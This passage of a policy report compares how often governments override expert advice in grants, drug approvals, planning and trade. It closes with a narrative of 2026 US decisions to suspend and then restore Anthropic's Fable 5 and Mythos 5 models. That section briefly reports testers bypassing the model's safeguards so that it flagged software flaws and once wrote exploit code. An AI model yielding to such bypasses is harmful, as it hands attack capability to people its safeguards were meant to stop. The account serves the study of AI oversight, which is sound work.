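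*Distributive Politics Inside the City* (Carozzi and Repetto, 2017) used close elections and found no evidence that Spanish city governments steered stimulus projects towards neighbourhoods that supported them. In Ghana, districts aligned with the national government received lower grants on average. *In the Grip of Whitehall* (Lockwood, Porcelli and Rockey, 2024) used close elections in English councils from 1998 to 2015 and found that Labour or Conservative control had no effect on council spending or tax rates. This does not contradict the English grant studies, because the paper held the central grant constant and examined what councils did with it.

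In 2013, Miriam Golden and Brian Min reviewed more than 150 studies from about three dozen countries. Political motives influenced allocations in many of them, but the studies did not settle whether loyal supporters or swing voters generally receive more. The published record probably exaggerates the influence of politics somewhat, because researchers and journals have more reason to publish a scandal than a scheme that worked as intended.

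### Ranking and regression in the English Towns Fund

The Towns Fund is unusual because auditors published the officials' scores and a political scientist then used them in a regression. In July 2019 the British government announced £3.6 billion for struggling English towns, and in September it invited 101 of them to bid for up to £25 million each, or more in exceptional cases. Many of these towns were in marginal seats held by the governing Conservatives.

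According to the National Audit Office's *Review of the Town Deals selection process* (2020), officials started with 1,082 towns and kept the 541 with above-median income deprivation. They scored these on seven criteria, for a total of up to 10 points. Income deprivation counted for three points, and skills, productivity and exposure to a no-deal Brexit for one each. The other four points depended on officials' judgement of recent economic shocks, opportunities for investment and fit with other government programmes.

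The officials also wanted to help every region, so they sorted towns into priority groups by their scores within each region. Telford ranked only 92nd in England but was a high-priority town because its score was high for the West Midlands. The method therefore allowed for geographical spread before ministers made any choices.

| Officials' group | Towns | Officials' advice | Ministers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
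| High priority | 40 | Choose all; no explanation needed | 40 (100%) |
| Medium priority | 318 | Choose up to 60, with a brief reason | 49 (15%) |
| Low priority | 183 | Choose relatively few, with a strong reason | 12 (7%) |

Ministers chose all the high-priority towns, so they did not openly override the officials' firmest recommendation. For the remaining places, officials recommended no particular towns, only a pool and a rough quota. By a strict count, there were therefore no overrides, although ministers chose Cheadle, which ranked 535th of the 541 towns. They also invited 10 of England's 15 largest towns, which officials had suggested they consider excluding.

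The National Audit Office described the process without judging it, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Selecting towns for the Towns Fund* (2020) concluded that "the selection process was not impartial" and that ministers had based their reasons for choosing medium-priority towns on sweeping assumptions. It also noted that ministers had declined in writing to consult elected mayors. The ministry, MHCLG, replied that the poorer half of towns were all reasonable candidates, that ministers had wanted a mix of places, and that open competition would have favoured towns with experience of writing bids. Its senior civil servant was satisfied that the process met the Treasury's rules, and the ministry later explained the method in its *Towns Fund selection summary of accounting officer advice*.

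Hanretty (2021), in *The pork barrel politics of the Towns Fund*, matched the towns to parliamentary constituencies. Conservative-held towns were almost twice as likely to be chosen as the others, a gap of ten percentage points. Low-priority towns in Conservative seats were chosen more often than medium-priority towns elsewhere. Success rates were highest in marginal seats, including some that the Conservatives hoped to win, and about average in the safest Conservative seats.

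A minister might have accepted the officials' criteria but weighted them differently, for example by caring more about investment than deprivation. To test this, Hanretty ran 127 regressions, one for each combination of the seven criteria. In all of them, towns in Conservative-held seats were more likely to be selected, by a statistically significant margin. After allowing for the officials' rankings, towns in Conservative ultra-marginal seats were 45 percentage points more likely to be selected than a reference group of other towns (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 58).

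The New Statesman reported this increase of 45 percentage points as 45 per cent more likely, which is a much smaller effect. For a town with a 10 per cent chance, a 45 per cent increase would raise that chance to 14.5 per cent, while an increase of 45 percentage points would raise it to 55 per cent. The magazine's own analysis found that town residents with Conservative MPs received £57.44 more each from Town Deals than other town residents, after adjusting for income and employment deprivation but not for the officials' scores.

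Ministers might still have relied on factors outside the seven criteria, such as the poor transport links and coastal locations they mentioned. Hanretty calculated that a missing factor would need an association with selection thirty times as strong as that of the officials' rank to overturn the result. That is a demanding standard, but it depends on how much the rank mattered to ministers, who gave it limited weight once they had accepted the high-priority towns. The sharp rise in the advantage in marginal seats is stronger evidence, because a town's economic needs have no obvious connection with the size of its MP's majority.

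The Conservatives may have gained little from the choice of towns. In the December 2019 election their vote share was 0.22 percentage points higher in seats with chosen towns, a difference Hanretty could not distinguish from zero. Leigh found a larger swing to the Australian government where it had spent more, especially on roads, and Clegg and Davies found that parties running English councils did slightly better where the councils had received larger grants. The hope of an electoral benefit can influence a minister even if the benefit does not follow.

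### What a merit score adds

Most of these studies measure political influence on where the money went, and such influence can occur without anyone overriding technical advice. In January 1964 President Johnson wanted Charles Halleck, the House Republican leader, to help free the civil rights bill from a hostile committee. Kriner and Reeves recount that Johnson asked the head of NASA what the agency could do for Halleck's district. Three days later the two men were discussing research grants for Purdue University. If NASA's staff then recommended the grants, the files would show the agency's leaders following expert advice.

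Politicians can also exert influence before anyone applies, by choosing the programme or its rules. Etzerodt and Mau Pedersen argue that politicians may steer even formula grants, which many researchers treat as free of politics. A count of overrides would miss this influence. Conversely, a minister could override officials on half of all applications without changing each party's total, and a regression on district totals would not detect it.

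A merit score connects the two kinds of evidence. Without one, researchers have to stand in for need with figures such as average income, and they can't tell whether a favoured district simply submitted better projects. With one, they can estimate:

chance of selection = f(a + b × marginal + c × merit)

The function f keeps the result between 0 and 1. The term b measures how much being in a marginal seat helps a town, compared with a town elsewhere that officials rated equally highly. A positive b is more informative than an override rate because it shows which towns benefited from departures from the officials' ratings.

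The score also shows what departing from it might cost. Leigh had no official ranking for the Australian road grants, but a government-commissioned review of 80 projects found that 55 per cent had costs greater than their benefits. Only 20 per cent had benefits more than twice their costs, the minimum ratio that another federal road scheme required at the time.

However, controlling for merit can hide some political influence. If officials guess what ministers want and score marginal towns generously, the favouritism becomes part of the merit score, and b captures only what the ministers added. There is no evidence that this happened in the Towns Fund, but it was possible because four of the ten points came from officials' judgement. A researcher could check by controlling only for the other criteria, as one of Hanretty's 127 regressions did. This check would not detect political influence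 on the choice of those other criteria or their weights.

### Does it matter who controls the agency?

If political control causes favouritism, favouritism should be greater in agencies with more political appointees. Kriner and Reeves cite a 2010 study by Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen in which politicised agencies were more likely to direct money to districts represented by the president's party. They also cite Anthony Bertelli and Christian Grose, who found that Department of Labor grants favoured the president's core states but Defense Department contracts did not.

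*Partisan Procurement* (2021), by Carl Dahlström, Mihály Fazekas and David Lewis, examined US federal contracts from 2003 to 2015 and compared offices close to political appointees with better insulated ones. The politicised offices awarded more contracts without real competition, particularly in battleground states. When the White House changed party, the companies winning contracts changed more in the politicised agencies than in the insulated ones. The last result is the most useful for judging favouritism towards firms, because a company's ability to do the work should not change with the president.

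Presidents also appear to favour politically useful places when they make the decision themselves. *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures* (2015) reports that President Obama's disaster declarations in 2012, an election year, favoured both swing states and core states. Presidents have sole authority over these declarations, so the pattern is harder to attribute to Congress or an agency.

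These comparisons do not prove that independence prevents favouritism. Congress and presidents decide how much independence to give each agency, and they may keep control of the programmes that offer the most political benefit. Moving such a programme to an independent body might reduce favouritism less than the comparisons suggest. An independent agency can also have its own favourites, which a regression designed to detect favouritism toward the president's allies would miss.

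### From districts to AI companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that governments favour their allies, though the allies would be companies rather than districts. A government that controls contracts or the release of models could treat a company better because its executives support the president. Researchers could apply the method in *Partisan Procurement* to government spending on AI by comparing each AI company's contracts before and after a change of president, in both politicised and insulated offices. Fabre and Sangnier (2024) study whether French towns receive more discretionary grants while ministers with personal ties to them are in office, and researchers could ask the same about companies whose former employees or investors join a government.

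Regional favouritism might appear in grants for data centres, public computing facilities or research institutes. These have locations, so researchers could use the regression for congressional districts, with few changes, to test for it.

No one has produced a comparable estimate for decisions on releasing AI models. A release affects the whole country at once, so there is no neighbouring district to compare. De facto licensing in the United States began only in 2026, and the White House has not changed party since. There are also few developers and few decisions, and a company's relations with a government seldom depend on anything as close to chance as a narrow election.

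Even a long record of decisions would be hard to interpret without the testers' findings. A government might delay one company's models more often because it dislikes the company, or because those models are more capable and therefore more dangerous. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need test results for every model, including those released without delay, and much of that evidence is secret.

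## How often expert advice is rejected in drug, planning and trade decisions

An official who licenses a medicine or a power station judges one case at a time against a legal test, while a company waits for the decision. This is closer to deciding on an AI model than dividing a fixed sum among sports clubs is. The records are less complete than the auditors' grant files, but researchers have counted departures from advice in some of these fields, and a rough estimate is possible in others.

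### American drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Before a difficult decision, it can present the evidence to an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, with some patient and industry representatives. The committee debates in public and usually votes, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, classified 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, most about new products and the rest about new uses or safety measures for products already on sale. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of cases. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* counts 83 departures, in 62 of which the agency decided unfavourably after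 a favourable vote. The FDA was usually stricter than its committees, though Zhang and colleagues found it less likely than they were to adopt new safety measures. Only a divided committee vote predicted a departure. Media attention and committee members' conflicts of interest did not, Ross told MedCity News (*FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, 2019).

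A newer study found fewer departures, mostly in the other direction. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) followed 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency had departed from 36 (12 per cent) by November 2022. In 26 of these the agency was less cautious than the committee, for example by approving a drug the committee had voted against, and in 10 it was more cautious.

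Much of the difference comes from when the researchers measured the outcome. One year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA looked cautious. It had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that committees supported, and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed. By November 2022, excluding superseded votes, only 5 of 147 supported drugs were still unapproved, while 20 of 60 opposed drugs had reached the market. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, long enough for a company to run another trial. An approval on new evidence two years later is hardly a rejection of the original advice. The FDA more clearly rejected advice on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, when it approved them before getting the trial results that committees had advised it to wait for.

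The FDA could have asked its advisers about the new evidence but rarely did. It took eight drugs back to a committee for a second vote. Six of them had lost the first vote and won the second, and the agency approved all eight. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021. Neither override rate counts decisions made without consulting a committee, so the agency could follow nearly all the advice it received while asking for less of it. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the decline as a strategy to avoid scrutiny of controversial reversals, but it could also reflect the cost of meetings or greater reliance on the agency's own reviewers.

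Few of these departures are political overrides. Career officials sign most approvals, so the rates of 12 and 22 per cent mainly reflect how often one group of experts disagrees with another. Senior agency staff made even the most criticised decision of recent years, the 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a near-unanimous vote against it.

### The health secretary and emergency contraception

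In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped the FDA from allowing girls under 17 to buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive pill, without a prescription. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said the agency's scientists had found the pill safe and effective for all girls and women who could become pregnant. Sebelius answered that the manufacturer's studies had not covered the youngest of these girls, and that about a tenth of girls can conceive by the age of 11. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug before. President Obama, who faced an election in eleven months, supported the decision.

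In April 2013 federal judge Edward Korman ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions within 30 days. He called the secretary's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He relied heavily on the last point, because the FDA had allowed general sale of other medicines, some of them more dangerous, without requiring data on 11-year-olds. The government appealed, but in June it dropped the appeal and approved the pill for sale to all ages.

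Sebelius overrode the FDA openly, in a published memorandum, so a court could compare her reasons with the agency's usual practice. It was harder to tell who was responsible for an earlier refusal. FDA committees voted 23 to 4 for non-prescription sale in December 2003, but the agency refused it in 2004, under President George W. Bush. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later found that the officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and that senior managers had been unusually involved. A researcher comparing votes with outcomes would have recorded the refusal as an ordinary disagreement between the FDA and its advisers.

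### British infrastructure

In England, ministers decide on nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as airports, large solar farms and trunk roads. Between one and five planning inspectors examine the application for up to six months, then have three more months to write a report that recommends consent or refusal. The minister then has three months to decide and must publish a letter giving reasons. Opponents, or a disappointed developer, have six weeks to challenge the decision in court.

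The UK government does not publish how often ministers override planning advice. The Planning Inspectorate told Full Fact only that decisions on major infrastructure projects do not always match its recommendations (*How many major economic infrastructure project decisions have been taken*, 2026). In 2020, a junior minister was asked how often the housing secretary had granted permission in ordinary planning cases against an inspector's advice. The written answer (Pincher, *Planning Permission*, 2020) did not give that number, but said the secretary had made 27 decisions and gave two examples from previous Labour governments. The Scottish Government's *Planning decisions overturned* (2025) listed overrides for five years and explained that its older computer system had not recorded them.

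A minimum override rate can still be worked out for the present government. Full Fact counted 45 decisions on major projects between July 2024 and 9 October 2026, of which 44 were approvals. Ministers went against a recommendation to refuse in at least four of the 45 decisions, or about 9 per cent: Sunnica solar farm in 2024, the expansion of Luton airport and the relocation of a Cambridge sewage works in 2025, and One Earth solar farm in 2026. Because they refused only one project, they accepted at most one recommendation to refuse and overrode at least four-fifths of such recommendations. The law firm TLT advised developers in *Start spreading the news* (2025), on its planning blog, that there had never been a better time to apply.

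Some of the inspectors' objections were not technical. At Cambridge they thought the applicant had not shown a need for the move, according to FTB Chambers' *Secretary of State Grants DCO for Relocation of Cambridge Waste Water Treatment* (2025). In 2019 a minister approved a gas-fired power station at Drax against advice, and that disagreement was also partly about need, according to the High Court judgment on the case. Parliament meant to settle such questions in advance through national policy statements, which ministers write, so a minister who rejects an inspector's view of need may be correcting a reading of the government's own policy. The disagreement over One Earth was closer to one about danger. The inspectors recommended refusal because of flood risk, and the minister rejected their advice, according to TLT's *A solar decision, revised National Policy Statement for Ports and other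 news* (2026).

Ministers can also put off a decision, and a count of overrides leaves out decisions not yet made. *Dither and delay*, by the communications consultancy Cavendish, found that ministers missed the three-month limit on 10 per cent of the first 70 applications and 38 per cent of the next 65. *Recent solar DCO decisions*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, attributes solar farm delays under the last Conservative government to political concern about rural Conservative constituencies. Ministers postponed the decision on the Sunnica solar farm five times, for ten months in total, before their Labour successor approved it in the first week in office.

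Court challenges seldom change the result. A government-commissioned review found that only four had succeeded, according to Building's *Gove-commissioned report suggests reducing number of “bites at the cherry”*. A successful challenge may lead only to a second decision by the same government, as it did for objectors to the Stonehenge tunnel. The Court of Appeal (2024) described how a minister approved the reopening of Manston Airport in Kent against the inspectors' advice, a court quashed the approval, and the minister consulted twice more and approved it again. Developers who win in court may also have to wait for a new decision. A judge overturned a minister's refusal of the Aquind electricity cable to France in January 2023, but Smith (2025) reported in *Moving on up?* that the company still had no new decision.

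### Import bans and tariffs

Under section 337, the president can veto the US International Trade Commission's bans on patent-infringing imports but cannot impose a ban the commission has refused. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, counted six vetoes since 1975, and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, dates the latest to the Apple case of 2013. The commission itself had refused a ban on public-interest grounds only three times.

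Neither source gives the number of bans, so the exact rate of disapproval is unknown, but it must be low. An investigation the commission opened in 2025 was number 1,446 in its series. Most investigations end without a ban, but even if only 200 had led to one, the six disapprovals would be 3 per cent of bans.

Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers imports that are fairly traded but damaging. The US International Trade Commission decides whether a surge of imports has seriously injured an American industry and recommends a remedy, usually a tariff or quota. The president may adopt it, change it or do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Safeguards* (2021) counts 75 investigations from 1975 to 2018, of which 33 ended with a negative finding. In the other 42, presidents refused any relief 14 times, or 33 per cent. The full override rate is probably higher, because in six of the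 28 cases with relief the president gave only adjustment assistance, which helps firms and workers adapt to competition. When presidents refused relief, they sided with importers and their customers.

A president who departs from the commission's remedy must explain the decision to Congress, which can impose that remedy by joint resolution within 90 days. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Presidents do accept the commission's advice when it suits their trade policy. In 2026, Law360's *Trump Orders Quartz Tariffs Following ITC Recommendation* reported tariffs of up to 50 per cent on imported quartz surfaces.

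### Cannabis, ecstasy and the dismissal of David Nutt

British drug classification involves the home secretary and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, with no applicant. Ministers moved cannabis down to class C, the lowest, in 2004. In 2008, after reviewing the evidence on stronger strains and psychosis, a large majority of the council's members backed leaving it there. Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, rejected that advice. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, had already made clear that the government wanted cannabis back in class B, and it returned there in January 2009.

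In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy from class A to class B because it did less harm than heroin or crack cocaine, but Smith refused. The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, had just published an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and Smith publicly rebuked him for it. That October, a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy and accused ministers of distorting evidence. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt from the council, arguing that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several members resigned in protest.

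Johnson's argument was partly reasonable, since ministers must be able to count on an adviser's discretion about policy. But Nutt had spoken as an academic about published research, and the government had already rejected the council's advice on the policy. Dismissing an adviser under those conditions warns the remaining members that if they are overruled, they must stay silent or leave.

Scientists drew up their own principles within days, and the government published a version in March 2010. *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* commits ministers to respect advisers' academic freedom and not to prejudge advice before they receive it. Ministers should publicly explain any decision that conflicts with the advice, and should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. Advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate to take decisions based on a wide range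 of factors. The principles did not change ministers' legal powers. Ministers banned khat in 2014 and possession of nitrous oxide for its effects in 2023, both against the council's advice. In all four cases, ministers chose the stricter option.

### Replacing the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should have and when. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a presidential appointee, normally adopts its recommendations but can overrule it. In September 2021 the committee voted against Covid booster shots for workers at high risk of exposure. The director, Rochelle Walensky, recommended them anyway and publicly gave her reasons.

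Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. In May, without first consulting the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, he announced that the agency would stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 committee members, saying that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that declared conflicts had become uncommon on the committee, at about 5 per cent of members in 2024. Kennedy's replacements included several prominent critics of Covid vaccination.

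In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. The CDC's acting director adopted the advice, so the decision does not formally count as an override. The previous director, Susan Monarez, had lost the job in August. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded that she approve in advance whatever the committee recommended, which Kennedy denied.

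Replacing the advisers also gave Kennedy influence over vaccine coverage that he would not have gained by overruling them. Federal law ties free childhood vaccines for poorer families to the committee's votes and requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends. If he had simply disagreed with the old committee, its recommendations would have stayed in place. Australia's one-way veto on subsidised medicines creates a similar temptation to replace advisers.

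In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child, without a vote by the new committee. In March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, provisionally suspended that change and the appointments of most of the new members, finding that the government had probably broken the rules on balanced advisory committees and on its own procedures. A minister could avoid such a ruling and achieve much the same by waiting for members' terms to expire and choosing their successors carefully. A government could likewise choose a new head of an AI testing centre carefully.

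### How the rates compare

| Decisions | Adviser | Decision-maker | Cases | Departures from advice | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 2008–15 | Outside committees | FDA officials | 376 | 22% | Stricter |
| US drugs, 2010–21, to November 2022 | Outside committees | FDA officials | 298 | 12% | Less strict |
| British infrastructure, 2024–26 | Planning inspectors | Ministers | 45 | At least 9% | Approval |
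| US relief from fair imports, 1975–2018 | Trade commission | President | 42 | At least 33% | No relief |
| US patent import bans, since 1975 | Trade commission | President | Unknown | Six in total | Imports allowed |

These rates are mostly well below those in the audited grant schemes. The Australian sports minister's office and the Ontario labour minister's office chose more than half of their winning projects from below the officials' cut-off or top band. Those figures are shares of winning projects, so the comparable drug figure is the share of approved drugs that had lost their committee vote. Of the 162 new drugs the FDA had approved by November 2022 after a committee vote, 20 (12 per cent) had lost it.

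Fixed grant budgets and the choice of cases each explain some of the gap. The drug researchers counted every vote they could classify instead of starting from complaints. The FDA rates also describe decisions by officials, while the figures for ministers and presidents are fewer and less reassuring. Presidents refused relief to a third of injured industries, and ministers overrode at least four-fifths of planning inspectors' recommendations to refuse.

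### Testing the explanations

Publishing expert advice discourages politicians from overriding it only if the people who hear about the override object to it. Publication is the most popular explanation for why some advice is rejected more often, since grant applicants never saw the rankings, whereas drug committees meet in public and inspectors' reports appear with the minister's decision. But the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rejected published advice on cannabis, and presidents rejected published findings on imports. Voters who wanted a tougher drugs policy had no reason to punish Smith for defying her advisory council, and publicity about the disagreement made the government look tougher.

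The trade cases allow a better test of statutory wording because the same commission advises the same president under both laws. Section 201 requires the president to weigh the cost to consumers, other industries and national security, which the commission's finding of injury does not settle. Under Section 337, the president can only accept or reject a completed legal finding. Presidents departed from the commission at least a third of the time under Section 201 and very rarely under Section 337. The comparison is imperfect because a tariff affects a whole industry, while a patent ban often affects one company's products. Still, it fits the grant evidence, in which ministers who could cite "other factors" departed from the scores most freely.

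Court review explains less about how often officials reject advice than its reputation suggests. American courts have declined to review the president's disapproval of import bans in patent cases, yet disapprovals are very rare. British ministers are regularly sued over infrastructure decisions and still override recommendations to refuse projects. The threat of a lawsuit probably improves the reasons officials give. *DCO judicial reviews*, by the law firm BCLP, warns developers that a challenge is especially likely when the minister has gone against the inspectors, so officials have a strong incentive to draft their decision letters carefully. The courts were more effective against Sebelius, whose reason did not fit the FDA's own practice, but the pill still reached the shelves almost ten years after the committee first recommended it.

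Organised applicants seem to affect which way officials override advice more than how often they do it. A drug company can run another trial and a solar developer can lobby, while the people who might suffer a side effect or a flood are scattered and often don't know they are at risk. This fits the infrastructure approvals and the drugs that reached the market after a committee voted against them. Where no company was asking for approval, as with cannabis and ecstasy, ministers favoured restriction. The early FDA figures don't fit, because the agency was stricter than its committees even though companies had paid for every application. AI developers are also organised applicants, so the same pressure would push towards approval.

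Anticipation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Daval and colleagues suggest that committees may persuade the FDA, may predict what it was already going to do, or may work within an arrangement that the agency designed to get the answer it wanted. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee and writes the voting question, and British inspectors apply policy that ministers wrote. These arrangements would produce agreement even if no adviser changed their advice. The FDA departs from its committees more often when their votes are divided. This is slight evidence that it does not design the process to get the answer it wants, because it would then have less need to depart from a split committee. The pattern suggests that the FDA follows its advisers most closely when the evidence is clear enough for them to agree. Advisers on a new AI model would have few past cases to go by and may seldom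 have evidence that clear.

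## United States decisions on releasing frontier AI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government forced one company to withdraw two frontier models, then allowed them back, asked a second company to limit a launch, and finished a secret set of rules for later releases. To tell whether any of these decisions overrode expert advice, a researcher needs to know which expert body had examined the model, what it advised, who decided, and what reasons they gave. Letters, testimony and company statements usually show who decided and give a reason, but they contain very little of the advice.

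### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, this announcement began the process that led to Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

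The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could show the government a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

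The order mentions the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, only as someone to consult. It does not mention CAISI, the testing centre inside that agency, or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. It also does not name anyone to decide what happens when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Under the order as written, a developer who disagreed with the testers could still release the model.

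### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked help with hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had already worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations for thousands of hours in total to find weaknesses in the model's safeguards. It said that none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and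 that nobody objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that another person close to the company had told Reuters that the government approved the release. The last two claims come from Anthropic's side, and neither identifies the officials concerned.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were also testing Fable 5 that week. They got past some of its safeguards, and the model pointed out software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies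 contacted senior officials.

Anthropic says officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 p.m. the company received an "is-informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies a company that it now needs an export licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy's call.

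### What each side said

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

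A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls on its latest AI models (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The official also said Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

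A testing body could assess how badly the safeguards had failed, and intelligence agencies could judge who might misuse the model, but Anthropic's attitude is not a technical matter. If officials imposed the controls mainly because the company seemed dismissive, a better technical assessment might not have changed the decision.

Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that the exposed behaviour was routine work for people who defend computer systems, and that other public models could do the same. It said that recalling a model over such a finding would halt almost all new releases if officials applied the standard to everyone. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

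Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic about the weakness. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to what the researchers had found. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the Atlantic Council later put the number above 100. The signatories knew how defenders use such tools, but few are likely to have seen classified evidence.

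One argument for the government's decision does not depend on the Amazon finding being serious in itself. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could defeat the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a small bypass suggested that someone might find a larger one, and because the model was more dangerous than others, even a low probability of that could justify a temporary block. The argument supports a pause for testing more clearly than a 90-minute deadline, unless officials had evidence that someone was already exploiting the weakness. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of doing so, but Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic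 said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong users, and that suitable safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which suggests that Lutnick cared about who could use a model as well as how well its safeguards worked.

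On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The department had first reviewed the national security concerns, Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

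Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also said that several weaker models had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the one demonstration of an attack.

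CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic reported that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own report is not public. Anthropic benefited from this verdict, but it had good reason not to misrepresent a department that could reimpose the controls. If Anthropic's account is fair, the government's testers thought highly of the same safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate on 12 June. The testers and the officials could both be right, because safeguards can be much stronger than any competitor's and still leave a gap that worries the NSA. It is also unknown whether CAISI recommended lifting the controls or only reported its findings.

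### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and had limited the launch at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

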